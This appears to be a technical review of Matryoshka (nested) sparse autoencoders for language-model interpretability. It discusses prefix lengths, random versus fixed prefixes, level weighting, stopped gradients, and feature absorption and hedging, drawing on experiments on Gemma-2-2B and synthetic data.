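Here the nested dictionary ranks last in every column. Training settings probably explain part of the disagreement. The BatchTopK dictionaries also score below the lowest MCC among Chanin's 35, although the two measures are not identical. At $k=20$ the nested and BatchTopK dictionaries score almost the same. The clear gap is at $k=100$, which is about three times the true number of active features and well outside the range *SynthSAEBench* tested.

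*SynthSAEBench* left TopK out of its comparison, so the strong results for TopK don't contradict it, but they are a reason to test a nested dictionary with TopK on the same data. On present evidence, the nested loss can improve recovery when the data have a hierarchy, but whether it helps or hurts, and by how much, depends on the rest of the training setup.

### From synthetic data to language models

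Failure on synthetic data is more informative than success. *SynthSAEBench* presents itself as a lower bound because its features are fixed directions that add up linearly, as sparse autoencoders assume. A design that fails there is very unlikely to work on a language model. Success shows only that a design can find such features when they exist. The experiments can't establish that language models have features arranged in trees, or that every concept corresponds to a single direction.

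Synthetic experiments also can't supply the quantities the outcome depends on. How far a parent's latent tilts depends on how often each child occurs with the parent, and the risk of absorption depends on how strong the child is. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges that nobody knows the right number of features, the strength of their correlations or the depth of their hierarchy. Its synthetic data reproduces a pattern seen in language models, where nested dictionaries do well on sparse probing despite worse reconstruction. This makes the data more credible, though other kinds of data might produce the same pattern.

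Game-playing models offer an intermediate test, because a network trained on chess or Othello moves forms its own internal representation but the researcher knows the state of the board at every step. Bussmann and colleagues measured how well the latents matched known properties of the board and how much of the board they could reconstruct from the latents. Nested dictionaries did about as well as other designs up to an L0 of 150 and slightly worse above it. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the decline is partly because 150 active latents is a large number for the chess model, which has only 512 dimensions. Nested dictionaries may have no advantage at lower L0 because a property such as "white knight on f3" has no parent as obvious as "female" is for "Lily".

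## Training runs that compare fixed and random prefixes

The right prefix lengths depend on how many general features a model has, which nobody knows for a language model. Researchers therefore have to try different lengths and score the resulting dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues ran the most systematic tests, using activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

Their main dictionaries have the 65,536 latents and five fixed prefixes described earlier, the shortest of which has 2,048 latents. They trained one dictionary at each of five L0 values, from 20 to 320, on 500 million tokens of The Pile, a public collection of text. Each run took about 244,000 steps with batches of 2,048 tokens. At an L0 of 40, the nested dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary trained on the same data. The nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance,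 and the BatchTopK dictionary explained 72%.

This result supports nesting, but it does not show that these prefix lengths are better than others. Bussmann and colleagues tested such choices by training more dictionaries on 200 million tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time.

### The case for each method

Fixed prefixes create boundaries at arbitrary places. In the main dictionaries, latents 1 through 2,048 all have the same cumulative weight, but latent 2,049 has a different one. Random prefixes spread the boundaries over the whole dictionary. Bussmann and colleagues thought this could produce a more continuous hierarchy, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes the aim as robustness across levels of abstraction.

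The arguments for fixed prefixes are mostly practical. Bussmann and colleagues note that random lengths may complicate training on several GPUs. All the GPUs would have to use the same lengths at each step, and changing block sizes make it harder to divide the work in advance. When Bussmann first described the method, he also suspected, but had not measured, that fixed lengths would make training more stable and faster to converge. Nabeshima found this plausible.

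Random prefixes work on a language model. Nabeshima trained a dictionary of 25,000 latents on the small model trained on children's stories. Each batch used ten prefixes, nine random and one covering the full dictionary. One latent in this dictionary had a correlation of 0.98 with the general "female" latent from a dictionary of 300. In an ordinary dictionary of 25,000 latents, the closest match fired only on variants of "she". Reconstruction was worse, with the nested dictionaries often doing only about as well as ordinary ones 0.4 times their size.

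### What a Pareto distribution trains

Nabeshima drew the lengths from a truncated Pareto distribution. Suppose the exponent is 0.5, as in the synthetic-data experiment, and the draws lie between 1 and $N = 25{,}000$, rounded down to whole numbers. The chance that a prefix contains latent $j$ is then

$$P(b \geq j) = \frac{j^{-1/2} - N^{-1/2}}{1 - N^{-1/2}} .$$

The table gives this chance for several latents, and the chance that at least one of nine draws contains the latent. The last column is the average cumulative weight, which includes a weight of 1 from the full dictionary.

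| Latent | One draw | At least one of nine | Cumulative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| 10 | 31% | 97% | 3.81 |
| 100 | 9.4% | 59% | 1.85 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 21% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.37% | 3.3% | 1.03 |

Nabeshima always included the full dictionary because latent 10,000 would otherwise take part in only about one batch in 30, and the last latents in almost none.

The distribution also favors short prefixes. Half of the sampled prefixes contain at most three latents, which can reconstruct very little of a language model's activations. The extra weight on each latent therefore falls quickly with its position, and latents beyond the first few thousand are trained almost as in an ordinary dictionary. Nabeshima chose the distribution without much tuning and asked whether another might work better.

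Chanin sampled prefix lengths between 64 and 32,768 from a log-uniform distribution, in which each doubling of the length is equally likely. This was meant to mirror Gemma Scope 2, although McDougall and colleagues list no prefix lengths for that release. A prefix drawn from this distribution contains latent 100 about 93% of the time and latent 10,000 about 19% of the time. These rates are very different under other distributions, so a poor result with one distribution of random prefixes is weak evidence about another.

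### The direct comparison

Bussmann and colleagues compared fixed prefixes with random prefixes sampled from a truncated Pareto distribution, in dictionaries of 16,000 latents with 3, 5 and 10 prefixes. The two methods scored similarly on most measures, but random prefixes did slightly worse on spurious correlation removal (SCR) and sparse probing. They used fixed prefixes in their main experiment because of this difference and the possible trouble with using several GPUs.

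The comparison is good evidence that Pareto sampling has no large advantage at this size. It is much weaker evidence that fixed prefixes are better, because the two measures where they led are noisy. In Chanin's re-runs, described earlier, the smallest reliable difference between two single SCR scores was about 0.031 with ten latents zeroed and 0.086 with 500, compared with 0.035 for one-latent sparse probing. These thresholds cover only evaluation noise, and retraining the same design with another seed adds more noise.

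Chanin's audit also shows how large that second source of noise can be for nested dictionaries. The close variants in the audit were Matryoshka dictionaries with one to four random prefixes per step in addition to the full dictionary. Chanin trained each variant with three seeds on 300 million tokens, again at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. On one-latent sparse probing, and on SCR with five or ten latents zeroed, a different variant scored best with each seed, so someone who trained each variant only once would have picked the best number of prefixes largely by chance.

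Dictionary size is another reason for caution. Bussmann and colleagues compared random and fixed prefixes only at 16,000 latents. They ran their other tests at 65,536 because they had found that differences between designs grew with dictionary width, so a real difference between random and fixed prefixes would be harder to see at the smaller size.

The two methods probably also had different cumulative weights. If the exponent was again 0.5, half of the random prefixes had at most three latents, whereas the shortest fixed prefix in the standard five-level design would have had 512. Sampling a prefix more often has the same effect on the average gradient as giving it more weight, so the test probably compared two sets of weights as well as two ways of choosing prefixes. A cleaner test would draw one of the fixed lengths at random at each step, with probabilities that match the fixed weights,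 so that any remaining difference would come from the sampling.

### Three, five and ten levels

The number of levels affects how well nesting protects a parent from absorption. In the "female" and "Lily" example, the unabsorbed dictionary had the lower loss when $\lambda < \beta/(1+\beta)$. The same calculation works for any set of levels. If the parent's latent has cumulative weight $w_p$ and the child's later latent has $w_c$, the condition becomes

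$$\lambda < 1 - \frac{w_c}{w_p} .$$

Protection therefore depends on the relative drop in cumulative weight between the two latents. With $n$ equally weighted levels, this weight falls from $n$ in the first block to 1 in the last, so the highest possible threshold is $1 - 1/n$. Latents in the same block have the same cumulative weight, so their threshold is zero.

Bussmann and colleagues tested three, five and ten fixed levels with 65,536 latents. The table adds the highest threshold and the share of all pairs of latents that fall in the same block.

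| Levels | Prefix lengths | Highest threshold | Pairs in one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,192; 24,576; 65,536 | 0.67 | 47% |
| 5 | 2,048; 6,144; 14,336; 30,720; 65,536 | 0.80 | 37% |
| 10 | 384; 992; 1,956; 3,488; 5,916; 9,772; 15,896; 25,616; 41,044; 65,536 | 0.90 | 23% |

Three levels did better than five on loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations, but worse on absorption and SCR. Ten levels reduced absorption slightly more than five but did considerably worse on loss recovered and automated interpretability. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a latent from examples, and a judge model uses the description to predict where the latent fires. Bussmann and colleagues concluded that the exact number of levels is not critical and that five is a reasonable balance.

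The absorption results fit the calculation, in which going from three levels to five raises the highest threshold by more than going from five to ten. But as the number of levels rose, the first prefix also shrank from 8,192 latents to 2,048 and then to 384, and the full dictionary's share of the total weight fell from a third to a fifth and then to a tenth. Either change could explain why loss recovered got worse. A ten-level run with a first prefix of 2,048 latents would help separate the effect of more levels from that of a shorter first prefix.

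In the standard design, each block except the last is twice as large as the one before it. Extending that pattern to ten levels would have left only 64 latents in the first block, which Bussmann and colleagues considered too small. They instead set the block sizes using logarithmically spaced values between 128 and 8,192, rescaled so that the blocks filled the dictionary.

### Neighboring latents

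Nabeshima pointed out that random prefixes rarely separate adjacent latents, a weakness that more sampling is unlikely to fix. A prefix separates latents 100 and 101 only if its length is exactly 100. With the Pareto distribution above, this happens in about 0.05% of draws, or about one batch in 220 with nine draws per batch. For latents 10,000 and 10,001, it happens in about one batch in 220,000, which would be about once in a training run with as many steps as those for the main Gemma dictionaries.

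Nabeshima suspected that this allows absorption when a child feature occurs about as often as its parent occurs without it. In an absorbed dictionary, one latent activates for the child and another activates for the parent alone. If the two features also have similar magnitudes, the latents reduce the error by similar amounts. The loss then places them close together in the latent order, so few prefixes can include one without the other.

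The threshold formula supports the concern. If the parent is latent 100 and the child is latent 101, the threshold is only 0.0024, so a very small sparsity penalty is enough to favor absorption. Drawing 99 random prefixes per batch instead of nine would raise the threshold to 0.0048, and no number of draws could raise it above 0.0053. The increase is limited because more draws add weight both to the one prefix length that includes the parent without the child and to the lengths that include both.

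Nabeshima tried 100 prefixes per batch on the language model. At a quick glance, the latents looked similar to those trained with ten, and Nabeshima wondered whether using every prefix would make much difference. Using every prefix could be worse for neighboring latents. If all 25,000 prefixes have equal weight, 24,901 of them contain latent 100 and only one of those leaves out latent 101, so the threshold is about 0.00004.

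Fixed prefixes have a related problem inside each block, where no prefix separates any two latents. But latents on opposite sides of a boundary are much better protected than neighbors are under random sampling. With five equally weighted levels, the threshold is 0.20 between the first two blocks and 0.80 between the first and the last. Cumulative weight therefore falls only at a few boundaries with fixed prefixes, rather than in the thousands of tiny steps that random prefixes produce.

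Many of the latents that fire together share a block. In the 36,864-latent dictionary described earlier, an average of 22 of the 32 active latents were in the first block. If that split held on every input, about half of all pairs of active latents would be in the same block. Nesting does not directly protect the latents in such a pair from each other.

This may not show up in the usual absorption score, which tests whether a latent for a first letter stops firing on particular words. A letter is far more common than any one word that begins with it, so the letter's latent and the word's latent are likely to be in different blocks. An absorption rate of 0.05 is therefore weak evidence about pairs of similar frequency. Testing such pairs would require parent and child concepts that are both common, such as a part of speech and one of its main subtypes.

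### Prefix lengths in published runs

Later work has used a wide range of prefix lengths, including in models of images and products. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained a nested dictionary on representations of small image patches, so that each latent could be traced to a region of the image. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) applied the loss to vectors a recommender system had learned for fashion products.

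The table lists the prefix lengths next to the number of input dimensions. The last length is the full dictionary size unless otherwise noted in the entry.

| Run | Input dimensions | Prefix lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues, main dictionaries | 2,304 | 2,048; 6,144; 14,336; 30,720; 65,536 |
| Bussmann and colleagues, test of separate prefixes | 2,304 | 2,304; 4,608; 9,216; 18,432; 36,864 |
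| Nabeshima, children's stories | 768 | Nine random lengths per batch; 25,000 |
| Chanin's release, Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 128; 512; 2,048; 8,192; 32,768 |
| Chanin, benchmark audit | 2,304 | One to four random lengths from 64 to 32,768, plus the full dictionary |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 768 | 128; 512; 2,048; 4,096 |
| *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* | 2,304 | 4,096; 16,384; full width, up to about 524,000 |
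| Wittenmayer and colleagues | 512 | About 66; 311; 803; 1,786; 3,752; 8,192 |
| Alfasi and colleagues | 20 | 5; 10; 15; and so on to 50 |

Zhang and colleagues also used ten levels, for their 16,384 latents on an image model.

Few of these choices come with a specific reason. The clearest is for the narrow levels of 128 and 512 latents in Chanin's release, which make it easier to study the features that the dictionary learns first. According to the release notes, the settings were not heavily optimized. Wittenmayer and colleagues give the general rationale that the smallest group should learn coarse information and later groups should learn the detail. Alfasi and colleagues expected nesting to suit fashion because its categories form a hierarchy, from clothing to women's clothing to dresses, which explains why they used the loss but not why they spaced the levels evenly.

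A short first prefix has to compress many features into a few directions, which encourages hedging. A longer one has more room for them, but it puts more parents in the same block as their children. The first prefix in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* has 4,096 latents, more than the number of dimensions in Gemma-2-2B's activations, while the first prefix in Chanin's release has only about one latent for every 18 dimensions.

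A dictionary with a very short first prefix can still have a good full reconstruction. At layer 12 and an L0 of 40, the standard Gemma-2-2B dictionary in Chanin's release explained 72.6% of the variance, while the main dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, with twice as many latents, explained 70%. These figures do not show that short prefixes are better, because Chanin's dictionary was trained on 750 million tokens instead of 500 million and the evaluations may have differed. But they suggest that the poor loss recovered in the ten-level test was not simply the result of a first prefix of 384 latents. Both dictionaries have five levels, so if the levels are weighted equally, the full dictionary gets a fifth of the total weight, compared with a tenth in the ten-level test.

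## Training runs that vary the level weights and the gradients between levels

In the tests of three, five and ten levels, adding levels also reduced the full dictionary's share of the total weight. Two groups have separated these two changes on Gemma-2-2B by keeping the prefix lengths fixed and changing only the level weights. Researchers have also tried a more drastic change, which stops the errors of longer prefixes from training earlier latents.

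### From one ordinary dictionary to separate small ones

Putting all the weight on the full dictionary gives an ordinary sparse autoencoder, while the standard loss weights every level equally. Shifting more weight to the short prefixes reduces the full dictionary's influence on the early latents. In the limit, the first block trains like a small dictionary on its own, and each later block learns what the earlier blocks leave unexplained.

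The table compares five settings for a dictionary with five levels. A multiplier of 0.75 means each level has 0.75 times the weight of the next longer level. The threshold, derived earlier, is the largest penalty per active latent at which the loss still favors keeping a parent active alongside its child. The parent is in block 1, and the child is in block 5 or block 2.

| Setting | Weights, shortest to longest prefix | Full dictionary's share | Threshold, child in block 5 | Threshold, child in block 2 |
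|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0; 0; 0; 0; 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional to block size | 0.06; 0.12; 0.24; 0.47; 1 | 53% | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Multiplier 0.5 | 0.06; 0.13; 0.25; 0.5; 1 | 52% | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Multiplier 0.75 | 0.32; 0.42; 0.56; 0.75; 1 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Equal | 1; 1; 1; 1; 1 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The size-proportional row uses the block sizes of the standard 65,536-latent dictionary. Its weights nearly match those for a multiplier of 0.5, because the first four blocks double in size from one to the next.

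### Weights in proportion to block size

Bussmann and colleagues tested weighting each prefix's loss by its last block's share of the dictionary. With prefixes at 25%, 50% and 100% of the latents, for example, the weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of a third each. On average, this is the same as picking a latent at random at each step and training only the prefix that ends with that latent's block.

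This version had 65,536 latents and was trained on 200 million tokens. Its next-token loss was about the same as an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary's and better than the equally weighted version's. But absorption and spurious correlation removal (SCR) were both worse than with equal weights.

The absorption result agrees with the thresholds. Changing from equal to size-proportional weights lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.47 for a child in the last block, and from 0.20 to 0.03 for a child in the second. The SCR result is weaker evidence because SCR is very noisy.

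Bussmann and colleagues defend equal weights by arguing that the gap in next-token loss closes with more training, a higher L0 or a wider dictionary. Shifting weight to the full dictionary would then make the latents worse to reduce a gap that a larger run closes anyway. This argument is reasonable for large runs, but it is weaker at low L0, where their longer runs still showed some gap. It also does not cover variance explained, where the nested dictionary remained slightly behind. They did not report a longer run with size-proportional weights, so it is unclear how much of the absorption disadvantage would remain after 500 million tokens.

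Size-proportional weights also have the drawback of depending on the dictionary's width. A first block of 2,048 latents gets 3% of the total weight in a dictionary of 65,536, but only 0.2% in a dictionary of about a million. If the first block stays the same size, the loss approaches that of an ordinary autoencoder as the dictionary grows. Absorption in ordinary dictionaries gets worse with width, so this scheme would weaken the protection against absorption in the wide dictionaries that need it most.

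### Balancing absorption against hedging

*Feature Hedging* gives a different reason to reduce the weight on short prefixes. A suitable level weight might make absorption and hedging cancel, because they change an early latent's encoder in opposite directions. For example, absorption adds a negative component of "Lily" to the encoder of the "female" latent, so the latent responds less when "Lily" is present, while hedging adds a positive component and makes it respond more.

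The paper tests this on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, a parent and its three children. The parent is present on 25% of inputs, and each child is present on 15% of those inputs. The dictionary has four latents, and its short prefix, which has weight $\beta$, contains only latent 1.

With $\beta = 0$, latent 1's encoder had negative components along all three children's directions. When only the short prefix's error trained latent 1, which is equivalent to an infinite $\beta$, these components were positive. At $\beta = 0.25$ the two effects roughly cancelled, and the dictionary was close to perfect. By the hedging formula derived earlier, latent 1's decoder direction should also tilt only about 0.03 toward each child at this weight, compared with 0.08 for equal weights and 0.15 for an infinite $\beta$.

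The researchers started each run from the correct dictionary so that every run would learn the same latents in the same order. The experiment therefore shows how the loss changes a good dictionary, but it does not test whether training from a random start would find one.

#### Why the best weight differs between features

To see what the balance depends on, suppose both levels have an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, and latent 1 has direction $p + \varepsilon c$, where $p$ is the parent and $c$ is a child. Take an input that contains the child, and raise latent 1's activation slightly above its value for the parent alone.

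This helps the short prefix, because latent 1's direction contains a little of the child that the prefix is missing. The weighted error falls at a rate of $2\beta\varepsilon$. In the full dictionary, the extra activation adds to the penalty at a rate of $\lambda$ and brings almost no benefit, since the child's latent can supply the same small amount of the parent by turning its own direction slightly. When $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ are small, the two effects cancel if

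$$2\beta\varepsilon = \lambda, \qquad \text{where } \varepsilon = \frac{\beta q}{1 + \beta - q}$$

and $q$ is again the share of the parent's inputs that contain the child. If the left side is larger, the latent hedges. If it is smaller, the child absorbs part of the parent.

The tilt $\varepsilon$ grows with $q$, so the balancing weight is smaller for a common child than for a rare one. In the toy model, a penalty of about 0.017 would give a balancing weight of 0.25. With that penalty, the weight is about 0.9 for a child that appears on 2% of the parent's inputs, 0.2 for a child on 20%, and 0.1 for a child on 50%.

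*Feature Hedging* reports an experiment with these same three frequencies. The best single weight the researchers found by hand was about 0.17. At that weight, latent 1 showed slight hedging toward the most common child and slight absorption by the rarest, as the calculation predicts.

The paper suggests learning a separate coefficient for each latent. That would help when different parents need different weights, but in this example three children share one parent latent, and each needs a different weight. Balancing all three would require a coefficient for each pair of latents, which the paper also mentions. A dictionary of 32,768 latents has over 500 million such pairs.

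The calculation also shows that the best weight depends on how strongly the sparsity rule encourages absorption. A weight tuned at one L0 may therefore be wrong at another, and there is no reason to expect the toy model's 0.25 to suit a language model.

### Ten seeds per setting on Gemma-2-2B

The expected amount of hedging at each level depends on the prefix length. To measure hedging in a language model, *Feature Hedging* trained an ordinary dictionary on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained it on another 250 million. It gave an unextended copy the same extra training. If an old latent had included parts of features that now have their own latents, its decoder direction should lose those parts. The paper therefore compared each old latent's decoder direction in the two dictionaries and measured how much of the difference lay in the directions of the new latents, beyond what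 random directions would give.

Hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but it still occurred at 65,536. In one case, a new latent for CSS stylesheets took the most from an older latent for "rel", an HTML attribute that pages use when linking to stylesheets and other files.

The dictionaries for the weight experiment had the same prefix lengths as Chanin's release, so three of the five levels were in the range where hedging was severe. The researchers trained them with BatchTopK at an L0 of 40, on 500 million tokens from layer 12. They fixed the full dictionary's weight at 1 and used one multiplier for all the steps between levels. A multiplier of 0.75 gives these weights:

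| Prefix length | Level weight | Cumulative weight of its newest block |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.316 | 3.05 |
| 512 | 0.422 | 2.73 |
| 2,048 | 0.563 | 2.31 |
| 8,192 | 0.750 | 1.75 |
| 32,768 | 1.000 | 1.00 |

For each multiplier, they trained ten dictionaries with different seeds. Besides the SAEBench measures, they tested how well single latents detected parts of speech, using seven grammatical tags from a hand-labeled collection of sentences. Parts of speech are general and frequent, so they should be among the first things a nested dictionary learns, and both absorption and hedging should affect them strongly.

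A multiplier of around 0.75 gave better results than either equal weights or an ordinary dictionary on targeted probe perturbation (TPP), sparse probing and feature splitting, which was measured as the number of latents the dictionary needs to represent a first letter (fewer is better). Absorption was still low at 0.75, but spurious correlation removal (SCR) improved as the multiplier rose. The paper does not explain this, and notes that SCR and TPP are supposed to measure the same thing.

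Chanin's later audit found both measures unreliable, which makes the disagreement less puzzling. The evidence for 0.75 therefore comes mainly from sparse probing and splitting. Averaging over ten seeds reduces random variation by a factor of about three, so this evidence is considerably stronger than a comparison of single runs. But the experiment used only weights with a constant ratio between levels, so it can't show whether only the two shortest prefixes need less weight, with the others weighted equally. The hedging measurements make this a natural thing to test.

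### Comparing the two sets of results

Bussmann and colleagues recommend equal weights, while *Feature Hedging* recommends reducing the weight on short prefixes. Their recommendations may differ because they shifted the weights by different amounts. Size-proportional weights give the full dictionary 53% of the total, compared with 33% for a multiplier of 0.75. Dictionaries could well improve on some measures with a moderate shift and then get worse with a larger one.

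Both sources find that more weight on short prefixes improves SCR scores, the only measure on which both report a clear direction. They used different measures to judge the benefit of shifting weight away from short prefixes. Bussmann and colleagues looked mainly at next-token loss, while the argument for 0.75 is based on how well latents match concepts.

The tests also differed in the length of the first prefix, which had 2,048 latents in the size-proportional test, 16 times as many as in the multiplier test. A longer first prefix has less hedging, so reducing its weight should bring less benefit while still increasing absorption. Equal weights could therefore suit one set of prefixes but not the other.

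A multiplier of 0.75 is also similar to three equally weighted levels, because both give the full dictionary the same share of the weight and have the same highest threshold. The three-level test showed the same trade-off as size-proportional weights.

Repeating the multiplier experiment with the prefixes of the standard 65,536-latent dictionary would resolve most of this uncertainty. Until then, equal weights are the safer choice when low absorption is the main goal. A multiplier near 0.75 has better support when the first prefix is very short and the user wants single latents that detect concepts accurately.

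### Stopping gradients from longer prefixes

In the standard loss, the full dictionary's error also trains the early latents and pulls them toward absorption, so it might seem better to shield them from it. A trainer can do this by treating each partial reconstruction as a constant when computing the next one. The errors keep the same values, but the gradient for a latent $j$ in block $k$ becomes

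$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_j} = -2\, f_j(x)\, \beta_k\, r^{(k)} .$$

When the gradients between levels are stopped, only the level that ends with a latent's own block trains that latent. The level weights then lose most of their effect, because only one of them scales each latent's gradient and Adam cancels constant factors. With five levels, stopping the gradients corresponds to a multiplier that grows without limit, at the opposite end of the range from an ordinary autoencoder.

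Bussmann and colleagues tested this version too. Absorption improved at low L0, but next-token loss, sparse probing and SCR all got worse, so they did not pursue it. They acknowledged that better measures or a closer look at individual latents might reveal other benefits.

The blocks were not completely isolated even then, because late latents could still displace early ones under BatchTopK.

Nabeshima had also tried stopping the gradients and found that the late latents became much less interpretable. A milder version, in which longer prefixes had a reduced influence on early latents, seemed to have the same problem, and Nabeshima did not know why.

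Chanin argues that some pull toward absorption is useful because it counteracts hedging. Without that pull, the early latents hedge as much as they would in a separate small dictionary. Chanin therefore kept the gradients between levels when training the released Gemma dictionaries.

This would also explain the damage to late latents. In the earlier example, the best single latent was $p + 0.30\,c$, and stopped gradients would keep latent 1 there even after latent 2 is added. About 5% of the data's total squared length would remain as error, whereas a clean pair of latents would leave none. With many children, later latents would have more of this distortion to cancel, which would make them harder to interpret. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens in a language model. One test would be to measure whether late latents contain more negative components of their siblings when the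 gradients are stopped.

These results are fairly good evidence against stopping gradients completely. They are weaker evidence on only reducing them, for which the only direct evidence is Nabeshima's informal impression.

### Level weights in more recent work

Several papers from 2026 include level weights in their loss formula without reporting how they set them. Yu and Olson list the share of latents in each block and the other main training settings for their protein dictionaries, but not the level weights. *SynthSAEBench* went back to equal weights, even though two of the researchers behind *Feature Hedging* wrote it. The mathematics in *HiPACE* doesn't help in choosing the weights either, because its threshold for nested dictionaries does not contain them.

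Alfasi and colleagues may have tuned their level weights. Their loss has a weight for each of its ten prefixes, and they used Optuna, a program that automates the search for good training settings. Their list of final settings doesn't include the weights, so it is unclear whether the search covered them.

Their search maximized the average similarity of the products that activate each latent. The first few latents, which are meant to be general, had some of the lowest scores (about 0.08), while the best late latent scored 0.20. Tuning level weights to raise this average could therefore favor narrower early latents, which would work against the purpose of nesting.

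Gradient descent can't learn the level weights from the nested loss. Without a constraint, it would reduce the loss by shrinking every weight to zero. If the weights had to add up to one, it would shift them toward the level with the smallest loss. With BatchTopK, that level is normally the full dictionary, so the result would be an ordinary autoencoder. Learning the weights would require a separate target, and the available measures on language models are either noisy or cover only one fault.

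*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) keeps the level weights equal and instead restricts which latents can fire. It assigns many later latents to a parent in an earlier layer, and these latents can fire only when their parent does. If "Lily" is assigned to "female", silencing "female" also silences "Lily", so absorption between them no longer reduces the number of active latents. At an L0 of 80, the paper's four-layer dictionary matched or beat a four-level Matryoshka dictionary on absorption, splitting and next-token loss.

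This rule could make the weights easier to choose, since they would no longer have to prevent absorption between assigned pairs. The rule does nothing about hedging, but with it in place, a lower weight on short prefixes might reduce hedging without adding much absorption. Cao and colleagues do not report testing this.

Synthetic data with known features would be a good place to tune the weights. A dictionary for *SynthSAEBench* takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one H100 GPU, so testing ten multipliers with five seeds each would take roughly a day, even though nested dictionaries train more slowly. The best multiplier would depend on how often child features occur with their parents in the synthetic data, so the experiment would need to vary those frequencies before its results could be used to train on a language model.

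## What order trained dictionaries show

The early latents in a Matryoshka dictionary could fire more often than later ones, represent more general concepts, or be the same in every training run. Each kind of order could exist without the others. The mathematics relates most directly to firing rates, because the loss sorts latents by how much they reduce the error, which depends on how often and how strongly they fire but not on what they mean.

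### Firing rate by position

Bussmann and colleagues plotted how often each latent fires against its index in their 36,864-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B. The plot clearly shows the five blocks, with the highest firing rates in the first. The average rate per latent in each block is the block's average number of active latents divided by its size.

| Latents | Average firing rate | One firing per |
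|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,304 | 0.95% | 105 tokens |
| 2,305 to 4,608 | 0.13% | 770 tokens |
| 4,609 to 9,216 | 0.04% | 2,300 tokens |
| 9,217 to 18,432 | 0.02% | 4,600 tokens |
| 18,433 to 36,864 | 0.02% | 6,100 tokens |

The later rates are rough because they come from counts of only two or three active latents per block, but the sevenfold drop after the first block is much too large to come from rounding. In an ordinary dictionary with the same width and L0, the average latent at any position would fire about once in 1,150 tokens.

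The loss does not order the latents within a block, and Bussmann and colleagues did not sort them afterwards, so latent 1 should fire no more often, on average, than latent 2,000.

The loss sorts latents by something closer to their average squared activation than to their firing rate. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured average squared activation by position in dictionaries for the second layer of Gemma-2-2B. With fixed prefixes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents, it formed a separate plateau for each block. When they instead drew a prefix length uniformly at random at each step, most of the squared activation was in the first latents. In an ordinary dictionary, it was spread fairly evenly.

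Random lengths also improved the dictionary's scores in this experiment, whereas Bussmann and colleagues found them slightly worse on some measures. The two tests drew lengths from very different distributions, one uniform and the other Pareto. With uniform draws, half of the prefixes contain more than half of the dictionary, so late latents get much more training than with a Pareto distribution.

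Ordinary dictionaries also have a few very active latents and many rare ones, but at scattered positions, so the steps in firing rate do not mean that nesting makes activity more uneven. When Peter and Søgaard ranked the latents of ordinary TopK dictionaries by firing rate, the rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to rank over the middle of the range, and faster among the rarest latents. If this inverse proportion held throughout an ordinary dictionary of 36,864 latents with an L0 of 32, the most active sixteenth would supply about 23 of the 32 active latents, compared with 22 from the first block of the nested dictionary. The relation was measured at a different layer and higher L0 values, so the agreement may be partly luck, but it suggests that the nested loss mainly moves the frequent latents to the front.

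### Frequency is not generality

A latent can fire often without being general. About one word in twenty of English text is "the", so a latent that fires only on "the" would be among the most active in the dictionary. The loss would probably place it early, even though it is as specific as a latent for "Lily".

The main example of a general latent in a nested dictionary is the "female" latent in Nabeshima's dictionary for the model trained on children's stories. That dictionary also has separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". Bussmann and colleagues report a latent for female names without the gaps in activation that absorption causes.

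Nabeshima also compared whole dictionaries by matching each latent in a small ordinary dictionary to the latent in a 25,000-latent dictionary with the most similar activations, then averaging the correlations. At equal L0, the large nested dictionaries usually matched the small dictionaries better than the large ordinary ones did. The exceptions were the activations entering the model's first layer and the output of its first attention layer. Nabeshima still found some apparent cases of absorption in the nested dictionaries, though they seemed rarer.

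This is good evidence that nesting keeps general latents in the dictionary. The search for a match covers every position, so the result is not evidence that those latents come early.

Nabeshima also noticed that the weaker activations of nested latents sometimes made less sense than those of ordinary latents, and that small ordinary dictionaries had some of the same problem. Hedging could explain these observations, since it affects both small dictionaries and short prefixes.

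Chanin reports that one of the first 128 latents in the layer-12 dictionary from Chanin's Gemma-2-2B release fires, very noisily, on prepositions and subordinating conjunctions such as "in" and "because". In an ordinary dictionary, Chanin would expect absorption to break up a latent for such a general grammatical category. But these words are also extremely common, so their frequency alone could explain the latent's early position.

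#### Interpretability scores

Early latents may be easier to describe. In Bussmann's first automated interpretability tests, the shorter prefixes scored slightly better than ordinary dictionaries of the same size, and later groups of latents scored slightly worse. But all the averages were between 0.84 and 0.88, and Bussmann thought the differences might be noise.

Peter and Søgaard found a larger difference with a harder test, in which the language model Llama 3.1 70B predicted how strongly a latent would fire. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.74 for the innermost level of their nested dictionary and 0.57 for the outermost. In an easier test, where the model only judged whether highlighted words activated the latent, the first latents again scored above average, and scores then dropped quickly.

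These scores don't measure generality either. A latent that fires only on "Lily" is easy to describe, and could score higher than one that fires on all female words. Early latents are also more active, which may make their behavior easier to predict. The decline could also reflect a fault in the late latents, which may have to cancel the distortions that hedging causes in early ones.

#### Adding an adjective

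A general latent should stay active when the text becomes more specific. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests something close to this by comparing the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after an adjective, as in "yellow shovel". Across 200 hand-made sequences of up to five adjectives, adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents active on the noun alone, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

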